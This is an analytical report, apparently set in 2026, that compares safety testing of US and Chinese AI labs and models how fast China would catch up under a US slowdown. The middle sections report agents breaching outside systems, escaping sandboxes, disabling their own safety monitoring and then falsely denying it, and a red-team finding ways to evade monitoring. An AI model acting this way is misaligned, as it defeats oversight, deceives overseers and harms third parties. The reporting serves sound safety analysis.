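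In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions, for instance by sending phishing emails. It complied with 94% of malicious requests under jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the American models.

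CAISI ran that evaluation because the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for federal testing of foreign models, and it announced the results under the heading of "shortcomings and risks". A government that wants customers to avoid Chinese AI has an interest in such findings. But the difference between 94% and 8% is far too large to be explained by tone or choice of questions.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, is kinder to the Chinese developer, which also suggests that the agency doesn't simply look for bad news. GLM-5.2 is the open-weight model that Zhipu released in June. CAISI tested it in four ways:

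| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking with public attacks | Simulated office with 4 attacker tasks, hidden in emails, calendar events or documents; the best of 31 known attacks | No attack succeeded |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | Software that keeps searching for attacks that work on the particular model | Held out longer than other open-weight models, less long than closed American ones |
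| Malicious hacking requests | 30 openly malicious questions, with and without the best of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks that require turning a software flaw into a working attack, with up to 300 messages each | Never refused |

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so a user who got past the refusals did not necessarily gain much.

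The last two rows of the table show a weakness in how Zhipu trained GLM-5.2. The model recognises a request that sounds criminal, but it will do the same kind of work if the request doesn't mention a crime. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a similar problem. UK AISI and CAISI found that its safeguards did not stop it from developing exploits or attempting offensive cyber operations.

CAISI tested the American models with the filters their developers put around the public versions. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers, with only the refusals trained into them. Testing them this way fairly measures what a determined criminal could get from an open-weight model, but it is a less fair measure of the developer's effort, since Zhipu might well filter the version it hosts itself.

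The way a model is set up for testing can change its results a lot. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, August 2026) tested K3 through Moonshot's own service, with its filter and step-by-step reasoning on, and also ran the published weights on another company's servers, with neither. Some results differed several-fold. Agarwal's firm, Anzen Research, is little known, so the individual figures deserve caution, but the sensitivity to set-up is a good reason not to read small differences between models as differences in how careful their developers are.

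### What Moonshot left out

The Future of Life Institute did not grade Moonshot, so the launch material for K3 is some of the main evidence about the company's safety practices. As scaling01 pointed out, none of the 35 benchmarks in that material measured cyber, biological, chemical or other safety-relevant abilities.

Outsiders filled part of that gap. The British and American institutes published their cyber results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model, and Agarwal's audit followed in August. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released K3's weights with a technical report. But anybody deciding on launch day whether K3 was safe to use had no published test of dangerous abilities to consult.

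An open-weight model needs more testing before release than a closed one, because its developer can't fix or withdraw it once other people have the weights, as with Moonshot's K3. The Chinese labs have nonetheless published less about their testing than the American ones.

Open weights make Chinese models easier to check after release, although by then the results come too late to prevent it. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it without Zhipu's permission or a confidentiality agreement, whereas outside evaluators who test an OpenAI model before release need the company's approval to publish those findings. DeepSeek also releases intermediate versions from training, which researchers can use to study how a model's behaviour develops.

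### The American incidents of 2026

The most serious publicly known failures of control in 2026 happened at American labs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In June, one of them breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of the breach until September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

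Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. Four days later OpenAI described two more in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation.

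Anthropic has also had failures, including the unauthorised actions that led it to pause some training. Reuters reported in December, citing Bloomberg, that both companies had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal agents throughout. According to its public description of the system, which the Future of Life Institute summarises, a powerful model reads the agents' full conversations and reasoning and alerts staff to suspicious actions. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that a researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested the system for three weeks and found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also learned that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI says in *How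 we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI had one of the better published monitoring plans, but its monitoring still had a large gap. Outsiders could find it because OpenAI gave them deep access. Neither Zhipu nor DeepSeek has published a plan, so outsiders can't tell whether their internal monitoring has a similar gap.

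Known incidents with Chinese models are few and mild. Alibaba disclosed one in which an agent acted without permission, and the experts who graded the company thought it had dealt with the problem properly. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) reports another, in which Moonshot's K3 got onto the internet from a supposedly closed environment during a British security test. K3 exploited a configuration error in the test environment and did no direct harm. The incident is therefore weak evidence about Moonshot's own precautions, but it shows that Chinese models can now get out of a badly configured test environment.

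### Does publishing less mean taking less care?

The number of incidents the public hears about depends on how many there are, what share the lab notices, and what share of those it reveals. Suppose two labs each have 20 incidents in a year. The first notices 19 and publishes them all. The second notices 10 and publishes one. The second lab looks much safer even though it is worse at detecting incidents.

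Chinese labs may also actually have fewer incidents. Their models are weaker at hacking, so their agents would fail more often if they tried to break into something. If that is the reason, the advantage will disappear as the labs catch up. The short list of Chinese incidents is therefore very weak evidence of care, and OpenAI's 19 cases are not good evidence that it is the most reckless lab. Those cases do show that OpenAI's precautions failed repeatedly, and the delay in telling Australia also counts against its record on disclosure.

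The same problem affects the documents. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it is hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Zhipu, for example, has no public monitoring plan, but it told the institute in a survey that it logs all internal use of its models, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, and looks for abnormal activity, including unexpected actions by the AI. It also said it had a formal process for internal risks such as scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from the people supervising it. Nobody outside Zhipu has verified these claims, but the institute can't verify most of what American companies say either.

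Some American disclosure is compulsory. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. A Chinese lab that files its safety assessment with a regulator may publish nothing, so part of the difference in what labs publish reflects whether they report to the public or to a regulator.

If differences in publishing explained the whole gap in scores, the two countries would score about the same wherever graders look mainly at how models behave. The index shows some sign of this. In the current harms category, which relies heavily on benchmark results, the American companies' letter grades average about 1.5 and the Chinese ones' about 1.4. In risk assessment, which relies on published tests, the averages are about 1.8 and zero. But current harms also covers lawsuits over suicides, Grok's sexualised images of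 real people, and military contracts, which lower American grades and have little to do with whether a lab would notice a dangerous model.

Zhipu published much less about its testing of GLM-5.2 than Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6, a model of similar hacking ability. The common excuse that Chinese labs' weaker models need less testing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable at hacking as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, and noted that Zhipu had reported no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Anthropic had run controlled trials with human participants to find out how much Opus 4.6 would help someone with dangerous biology, a more expensive kind of test than most labs attempt. The comparison isn't perfect, because Opus 4.6 might have been more capable than GLM-5.2 in biology.

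The CAISI results point the same way, at least for misuse. DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak and hijack, whatever safety work the company had done in private, and GLM-5.2 still answered many biology questions that American models refused. CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with a group that included gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so the American companies' filters probably don't fully explain DeepSeek's worse results.

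There is much less evidence on loss of control. A model's refusal to help with a pathogen is weak evidence of whether its developer would catch its own agent sabotaging a training run. American labs do more visible work on this, though OpenAI's monitoring still had serious gaps in July. It is likely that the three leading American labs are more careful here too, and that DeepSeek and Moonshot are the most worrying Chinese labs, because outsiders know so little about their internal practices. But the American labs' precautions are still inadequate, even if the Chinese labs have fewer or don't disclose them, and xAI, which is American, has little advantage over the Chinese labs.

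## How fast would China catch up if only Western labs slowed down?

If American labs stopped frontier development completely with a six-month lead, Chinese labs would probably need 7 to 12 months to catch up. They would need more than six months because some of their current speed comes from American work, and they would have less left to learn from it as they approached a frontier that had stopped moving. A six-month pause would therefore use up most of the lead, but not all of it.

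### A lead is not a savings account

The simplest assumption is that each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. In an older interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, Amodei imagined a two-year American lead and suggested spending six months of it on safety. If the lead were only six months, a pause of that length would eliminate it under the same assumption.

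This assumes that Chinese labs would keep their current pace whatever American labs did. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, built on Chinese chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through distillation, espionage and other routes.

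Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, builds a mathematical model on a similar division. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, writes the follower's speed as

speed = a + δG

where a is the follower's own research, G is the capability gap, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. A follower far behind has a lot to copy. One that has nearly drawn level has very little, and has to rely on a.

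### What happens after a complete halt

Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly the follower's speed. Since diffusion depends on the gap, the follower slows down too, and its speed after t months is

speed = (a + δG₀) × e^(−δt)

where G₀ is the gap on the day of the halt. The follower draws level when diffusion has stopped contributing and its speed has fallen to a. Setting the speed equal to a and solving for t gives the catch-up time:

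catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The ratio u is the speed the follower gets from diffusion divided by the speed it gets from its own research, at the moment of the halt. If u is 1, each supplies half of the follower's speed, and if u is 3.9, diffusion supplies 80%.

The simple accounting uses the raw lead, which is the time the follower would need if it never slowed down, G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead gives

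catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With no diffusion this ratio is 1, and the simple accounting is right. The ratio rises with u. For a six-month lead:

- If u = 3.9, the ratio is 4.9 × 1.589 / 3.9 ≈ 2.0, so catching up takes about 12 months.
- If u = 1, the ratio is 2 × 0.693 / 1 ≈ 1.39, so catching up takes about 8.3 months.

The next table follows the gap in both cases. It measures the gap in months of American progress at the speed before the halt.

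| Months since the halt | Gap if u = 3.9 | Gap if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 8.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | China ahead |

The two columns hardly differ for the first three months, because Chinese labs start out at nearly full speed in either case. The fading of diffusion therefore does little to reduce the lead lost in a short pause. In a complete halt of six weeks, American labs would lose about 1.3 months of their lead, almost as much as the simple accounting predicts. Most of the extra catch-up time comes at the end, because Chinese labs take a long time to close the last month or two of the gap.

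The usual measure of the lag, which is how long ago American models reached the current Chinese level, would be misleading during a halt. If u = 3.9, Chinese models six months into the halt would be at the level American models had reached 1.9 months before it began. The measured lag would have risen from 6 months to 7.9, although the real lead had shrunk by two-thirds. The measured lag would keep rising to 12 months, then drop to zero when a Chinese model drew level.

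The American lead could also grow back after a pause. If American labs restarted at their old speed after six months, Chinese labs would be close behind with little to copy, and would at first progress at less than half the American speed. By the same formulas, six months after the restart the gap would have grown from 1.9 months to 4.1, and after a year to 5.2. This assumes that China's own research would stay as slow as it was before the pause, which is the weakest assumption in the model.

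### Slowing down without stopping

Most proposals, including Amodei's, would slow development without stopping it. If American labs keep moving at some steady speed ν, they add ν to the gap each month while Chinese labs take a + δG away. The gap then settles where the two balance:

settled gap = (ν − a) / δ

Chinese labs overtake only if the American frontier's speed (ν) is lower than the speed of China's own research without any help (a). If diffusion supplies 80% of Chinese speed, American labs could cut their speed to just over a fifth of its current level and never lose the lead, but they could cut it only to half if diffusion supplies 50%.

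A slowdown could leave American labs ahead but make their lead less secure, because a smaller gap leaves less time to react. If u is 3.9 and American labs drop to half speed, the gap eventually settles at about 37% of its original size, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 6.8. The fall is gradual, and the catch-up time would still be about 8 months after a year at half speed.

These are calculations from the model's constant-speed formulas, as are the other figures in this table:

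| American speed, compared with before | Settled gap if u = 3.9 | Catch-up time if u = 3.9 | Settled gap if u = 1 | Catch-up time if u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100% | 12.0 months | 100% | 8.3 months |
| Three-quarters | 69% | 9.8 months | 50% | 4.9 months |
| Half | 37% | 6.8 months | shrinks towards zero | shrinks towards zero |
| A quarter | 6% | 1.5 months | none | China overtakes after 13 months |

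If Western labs slowed to half speed, their lead would be fairly safe as long as Chinese labs depend heavily on American work. If Chinese labs get only half their speed from that work, the same slowdown would gradually eliminate the lead.

### Where the twelve months come from

Gan's 12-month catch-up time comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. They put the raw American lead at "about 4-8 months" in August, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. Both figures are judgements, and the post shows no calculation for either.

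Gan then worked backwards to find what share of Chinese progress must come from diffusion for both judgements to hold. If the catch-up time is 12 months, the share is 94% for a 4-month lead, 80% for a 6-month lead and 58% for an 8-month lead. In a fuller version of the model, where research accelerates, the share for a 6-month lead is 81%.

So the 81% follows from two judgements and a formula, and nobody has measured it. Citing it as evidence that China mostly copies would be circular, because the calculation already assumes that China would slow down sharply without American work.

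The group's earlier work gives these judgements only limited support. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written about an earlier scenario, put China 3 to 6 months behind through 2028 despite having about a fifth of America's compute. It explained the small gap mainly by China putting most of its chips into a single national project while American chips stayed scattered among many companies. That is a reason to expect strong Chinese research even without copying. In a separate discussion of talent, the group added that methods leak in both directions, because companies read one another's papers, talk to rival models and hire rival researchers. Such leaks count as diffusion, so diffusion could account for a large share of Chinese progress even if distillation explains only a small part, but the group did not estimate diffusion's share.

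### If China's own research is stronger

The fuller version of Gan's model covers the future period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. For the model to fit a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, China's own research must run at only 13% of the American pace when the two are compared at the same capability and date.

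Thirteen percent of the American pace is very slow. The model assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a lab with four times the chips works twice as fast. By that rule, a lab with 1.7% of the American compute, or about one fifty-eighth, could work at 13% of the American pace.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American lab has an advantage of about 3.5 to 1 over a Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this makes the American lab's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, as the square-root rule also predicts. China's research would then run at about 53% of the American pace, four times the pace that the 12-month figure implies.

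Gan reports how the catch-up time changes as the follower's own research gets stronger, with the lag held at six months:

| Own research, compared with the leader's pace | Diffusion's share of initial progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 0.27 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 0.42 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 0.71 | 0% | 6.0 months |
| 1.00 (the leader's compute) | 0% | 4.4 months |

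A follower with as much compute as the leader needs less than six months to catch up because it has more chips than the leader had when it made the same progress. Chinese labs have far less compute. At Parrack's 53%, catching up takes about 7 months, between the third and fourth rows. The constant-speed formula gives about 8 months because it leaves out the growth of compute.

Chinese labs may be able to do less alone than their compute suggests, because progress also depends on knowing which experiments to run, and they have learned a lot of that from American results. But some of the help that tilmanr and Schaeffer count as American would not fade as the gap closed. Smuggled chips and training environments bought from American suppliers are just as useful to a lab that has nearly caught up. In the model, this help belongs in *a*, which makes *a* larger and the catch-up time shorter.

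The 2026 crackdown on distillation and chips is a partial test of how much Chinese progress depends on diffusion. If diffusion supplied four-fifths of that progress, cutting off much of it should have slowed Chinese labs sharply. Zhipu missed its November release, and the American lead on the Artificial Analysis index grew. But that growth spans little more than a month, chip supply tightened at the same time, and American progress was speeding up. The evidence is consistent with diffusion supplying a large share of Chinese progress, but it does little to rule out a moderate share.

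The strength of China's own research also determines whether it would stay ahead after overtaking Western labs. Gan works out a case in which the leader pauses for three years while the follower continues. The follower catches up after 12 months, but the leader still finishes first, in month 39.6, because the follower advances so slowly once it has nobody to copy. If the follower's own research ran at 53% of the leader's pace, then by the same equations it would finish in about month 28, before the leader restarted.

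The model makes a Chinese lead look more lasting than it would be, because it assumes that diffusion runs only from the United States to China and stops once China is ahead. American companies could learn from a Chinese leader that kept publishing its weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers already build products on Chinese open models.

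### If AI speeds up research

The constant-speed formulas treat a as fixed, but the speed of research has not been constant. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and the speedup began in April 2024. Amodei thinks progress has become drastically faster again since the summer of 2026 because AI is doing more of the work of building its successors.

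Chinese labs can use AI in their research too, including American models while those are on sale. A Chinese engineer who uses an American coding agent gets more done even if the lab never trains on its output. This help would continue during a pause until the lab had a model of its own that was just as good.

Gan's fuller model allows for some of this, since it makes research at the end of the period ten times as fast as at the start for the same compute. The estimate is still 12 months because Gan fitted the other numbers to produce that result. But in the model, the same capability gap takes less time to close as chips accumulate. If both countries froze their models for a year and China then resumed alone, it would catch up in 8.6 months. After a two-year freeze, it would need only 5.7 months to close the same gap.

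More AI labour might help China less than it appears to. *Why America Wins* describes a forecast in which near-superintelligent systems increase the supply of research talent a thousandfold but speed up progress only 25-fold, because researchers still need chips to test their ideas. If that is right, automated research favours whichever side has more chips.

The timing of a slowdown also matters because development accelerates. In the fuller model, full-speed development covers the first half of the capability scale in about 15 months and the second half in about 3. A rule that slows American labs mainly in those last months gives Chinese labs time to draw close when capabilities are highest. Gan compared several rules. All of those below keep the lead, but by very different margins.

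| American policy | Shortest catch-up time at any point |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 9.9 months |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 4.5 months |
| Research only with older models | 3.9 months |
| A ceiling on monthly risk | 1.5 months |

The second row resembles a proposal by Lifland and colleagues, who would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for safety research with published results. The third row resembles the waiting period that Amodei wants in law, although his 60 to 90 days is much shorter than the 9 months that Lifland and colleagues suggest.

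These margins also depend on the low figure for the pace of China's own research. With that figure, American labs keep the lead as long as they devote at least 0.86% of their compute to capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. That minimum rises with the square of China's relative pace, so it would be about 14% if China's own research ran at 53% of the American pace. American labs would then lose the lead if they stayed at 5% for long enough.

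Lifland and colleagues answer that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. That works if somebody notices in time and the labs can restart quickly. A catch-up time of 9 months leaves plenty of time to do both, but 1.5 months leaves very little, especially because outsiders learn how good a Chinese model is only after its release.

### If American labs keep their best models internal

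Chinese labs can distil only the models they can access, so withholding the best Western models slows diffusion. Gan estimates that halving the diffusion rate would lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting China's own research speed by a quarter would lengthen it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity, as chip controls might do, would lengthen it to 13.3.

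A completely secret model would delay China's catch-up more than these averages suggest. With nothing to copy, Chinese labs would have to match it through their own research. At u = 3.9 that research runs at about a fifth of the old American speed, so each month of hidden American progress would take them about 5 months to match, or 2 months at u = 1. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before its launch, and a hidden lead of that size would add roughly 3 to 7 months to the catch-up time.

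This optimistically assumes that nothing leaks. Researchers change jobs, and even a rumour that a method works saves a rival some failed experiments. Theft would be far worse, because diffusion in the model is gradual, whereas somebody who copies an AI system's weights gets the whole system at once. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight, and Lifland and colleagues say that American companies are far from secure against attack by a state.

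Poor security is a risk during a slowdown, but it is also a reason for one. If labs race ahead without protecting their weights, China may steal their best models. Lifland and colleagues think that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could leave the United States with a larger lead when superhuman systems arrive. Anthropic gave the security of its weights as one reason for delaying pretraining in November, so at least one lab is trying to use a delay this way. The argument fails if a company slows down without improving its security.

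### Starting from the gap in December 2026

The lead has grown since the AI Futures Project's August estimate. Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, which is within the 6 to 10 months that the capability scores support.

The formula for the catch-up time needs the time Chinese labs would take to close the gap at their present speed. For Claude Fable 5.2, the trends of the fastest Chinese labs put this at 8.5 to 11 months from its release in November. Those trends assume that Chinese labs never slow down, so a complete American halt would stretch them:

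| Assumption about Chinese labs | Ratio of catch-up time to raw lead | Time to match Fable 5.2 after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Own research at 53% of the American pace, fuller model | about 1.2 | 10 to 13 months |
| Half of their speed comes from diffusion (u = 1) | 1.39 | 12 to 15 months |
| Four-fifths comes from diffusion (u = 3.9) | 2.0 | 17 to 22 months |

The first two rows are more believable, because the third requires Chinese labs to do less research of their own than their chips and published engineering suggest. A halt in November would have given American labs about a year, and perhaps a few months more, before a Chinese model caught up. That is close to what the AI Futures Project estimated in August, but it is based on a larger gap and a China less dependent on Western labs.

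## Does America's larger supply of computing power make a slowdown affordable?

The United States has roughly seven to nine times as much AI compute as China. With that advantage, American labs could probably slow down partially for a year or two and stay ahead, but they would not stay ahead through a complete halt of the same length. American labs that slow down keep their lead only while they advance faster than Chinese labs could on their own, and the speed of Chinese labs depends heavily on how many chips they have.

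### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives similar shares of 77% and 12%. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Parrack uses nine to one.

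Other measures give very different ratios. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, but it counts weak and strong chips equally. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) compares the power capacity of data centres, many of which do little AI work. At the other extreme, David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites estimates of how much computing capacity each country's chip companies will produce in 2026. That comparison leaves out the American chips that Chinese labs buy, smuggle or rent.

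| Measure | United States | China | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of AI compute since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 | Epoch AI |
| AI chips, end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 | CSIS |
| Data-centre power, end of 2026 | 56 GW | over 24 GW | 2 | Everlyn and colleagues |
| Chip output in 2026, in units of Nvidia's B300 | 6.89 million | 62,000 to 160,000 (Huawei) | 43 to 111 | Feith |

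The gap in compute is smaller between leading labs than between the two countries, probably because several large American companies divide the national total. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Smaller Chinese labs have much less. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

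Chinese labs are held back partly by a lack of money. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* notes that Alibaba, one of the richest, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, runs one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity at 286 megawatts across four buildings, one of which had not started operating. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images to work out how much heat the buildings can remove, and therefore how much power the machines inside can draw.

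They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were inside the other three. The result was 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, an American chip from 2022. The 90% range is 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger.

Electricity explains only part of that difference. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) put Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts. If Horinger's three working buildings have three-quarters of the site's power, Horinger gets only about a third as much compute from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does. China is adding power quickly, and *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) suggests that this could help it narrow the gap. But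 China also needs chips to use that power, and all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, about 907,000, would provide roughly three-fifths of Colossus 2's compute.

Huawei is unlikely to close the gap in computing power soon. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect it to produce roughly 4% as much compute as Nvidia. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives the same figure for 2026, using deliberately generous assumptions, and projects 2% for 2027. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't buy the extreme-ultraviolet machines needed to make the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML has ever managed to build these machines, and the AI Futures Project expects China to need many years to catch up.

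Demand for AI chips inside China already exceeds what Huawei can make. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company had put its plans to sell abroad on hold.

DeepSeek is moving some of its work to Huawei's chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026) reports that the Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one DeepSeek model. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, describes a reported plan to install 160,000 chips from that family at a new site in Inner Mongolia. If each matched an H100, which is probably generous, the site would have about twice Horinger's capacity and a seventh of what Colossus 2 has now. Weaker chips are better suited to answering users' questions than to training, so the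 main benefit for now may be that DeepSeek can keep its Nvidia chips for research. When Blablová and Rahman compared the two countries' hardware in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, China's top developers, including DeepSeek, still relied mainly on Nvidia.

The 9,800 exaflops in Hart's title is the Chinese government's target for 2030. That equals roughly 10 million H100s, each running at its usual training speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Feith's figures put American output in 2026 at the equivalent of about 17 million H100s, counting each B300 as roughly 2.5 H100s. So even if China meets its target, its total computing power in 2030 would be less than American production in 2026 alone.

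### What export controls add

Chinese labs buy the American chips that Washington allows Nvidia to sell, get banned ones through smugglers, or rent chips in data centres outside China. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets the rentals. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that Washington and the American labs moved against smuggling, overseas rental and distillation in the same month.

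Moonshot reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas chips. The Business Times attributed this to unnamed sources, who may have their own reasons for saying that the controls hurt. But the estimate is plausible. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, a lab must lose about three-quarters of its chips to slow to half speed. That would mean Moonshot does most of its work on chips it rents overseas.

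According to RAND's analysis, the effect is hard to see in any one model because even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A Chinese lab can usually find enough chips for one big training run, but that leaves few for experiments, for a second approach in case the first fails, or for serving customers whose payments would fund the next model.

The size of the lead depends a lot on these export controls. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that with access to Nvidia's previous generation of chips, Chinese labs could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more money. Scott Alexander's 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, reports the institute's projections for the compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times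 as much as China without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed exports of advanced chips.

### Forethought's argument

In an article for Forethought, Parrack assumes that the safety case for pacing is sound and asks whether the harm to US national security would be acceptable. Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running frontier research below its maximum speed, for instance by capping the compute that labs use for it, while still selling and using AI. Parrack concludes that the harm seems acceptable because America's lead of several years in compute matters more than its lead of a few months in models.

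The first step in the argument is to estimate how much extra chips speed up research. More compute lets a lab run more experiments at once and use more AI researchers, but doubling the chips less than doubles the progress, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Under the square-root rule, a 3.5-fold edge in compute makes research √3.5 ≈ 1.87 times as fast, close to Parrack's estimate of 1.9.

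An American lab could therefore match the Chinese lab's research speed with 1/3.5, or 29%, of its chips. Or it could use twice as much compute for research as the Chinese lab, which would take 57% of its chips and make its research about 1.4 times as fast. Either way, the remaining chips could go to safety, security and customers.

Parrack also argues that the United States could use its compute lead to run more copies of its models, as workers in the economy or as defenders against attacks by Chinese AI. This advantage doesn't depend on faster research. If American and Chinese models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies, a figure Parrack calls something of a floor. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, half of which goes into research. If an American lab matches that half, the United States has 8.5 units left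 to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. This assumes only one American lab, but if four each matched the Chinese effort, the ratio would still be 14.

The research half of the argument omits diffusion. Chinese labs gain from it as well as from their own research, so an American lab's lead will shrink if it only matches their research. The table uses Gan's equations to estimate roughly how much. It assumes an 8-month lead, Chinese research that runs at 53% of the American speed without outside help, and enough diffusion to keep the lead steady at present.

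| Share of research chips the American lab keeps on capabilities | Compared with the Chinese lab | American speed | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 100% | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 57% | 2 times | 76% | 5.9 months | 4.9 months |
| 29% | equal | 53% | 4.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 14% | half | 38% | 2.6 months | none |

American labs could match the Chinese research effort for years without China overtaking them, but they would lose half their lead in the first year. Spending twice what the Chinese lab spends would not make the lead grow unless American labs also cut off much of the diffusion, although Parrack suggests it could.

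Three weeks after Parrack's article, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed a concrete version of this policy in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Companies would publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, then move compute away from capability research. Larsen and Dean's example company starts with 64% of its compute on that research and 19% on serving customers. They estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would leave the example company's capability research with a little under a quarter of its current chips, and by the same equations an 8-month lead would fall to about 3.5 months by the end of 2027. Larsen and Dean don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

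### Setbacks and stolen weights

Parrack also thinks pacing might slow development less than it appears to, because hurrying causes setbacks. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. Its agents took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and pulled US Census data with access keys they found online. The company has notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents.

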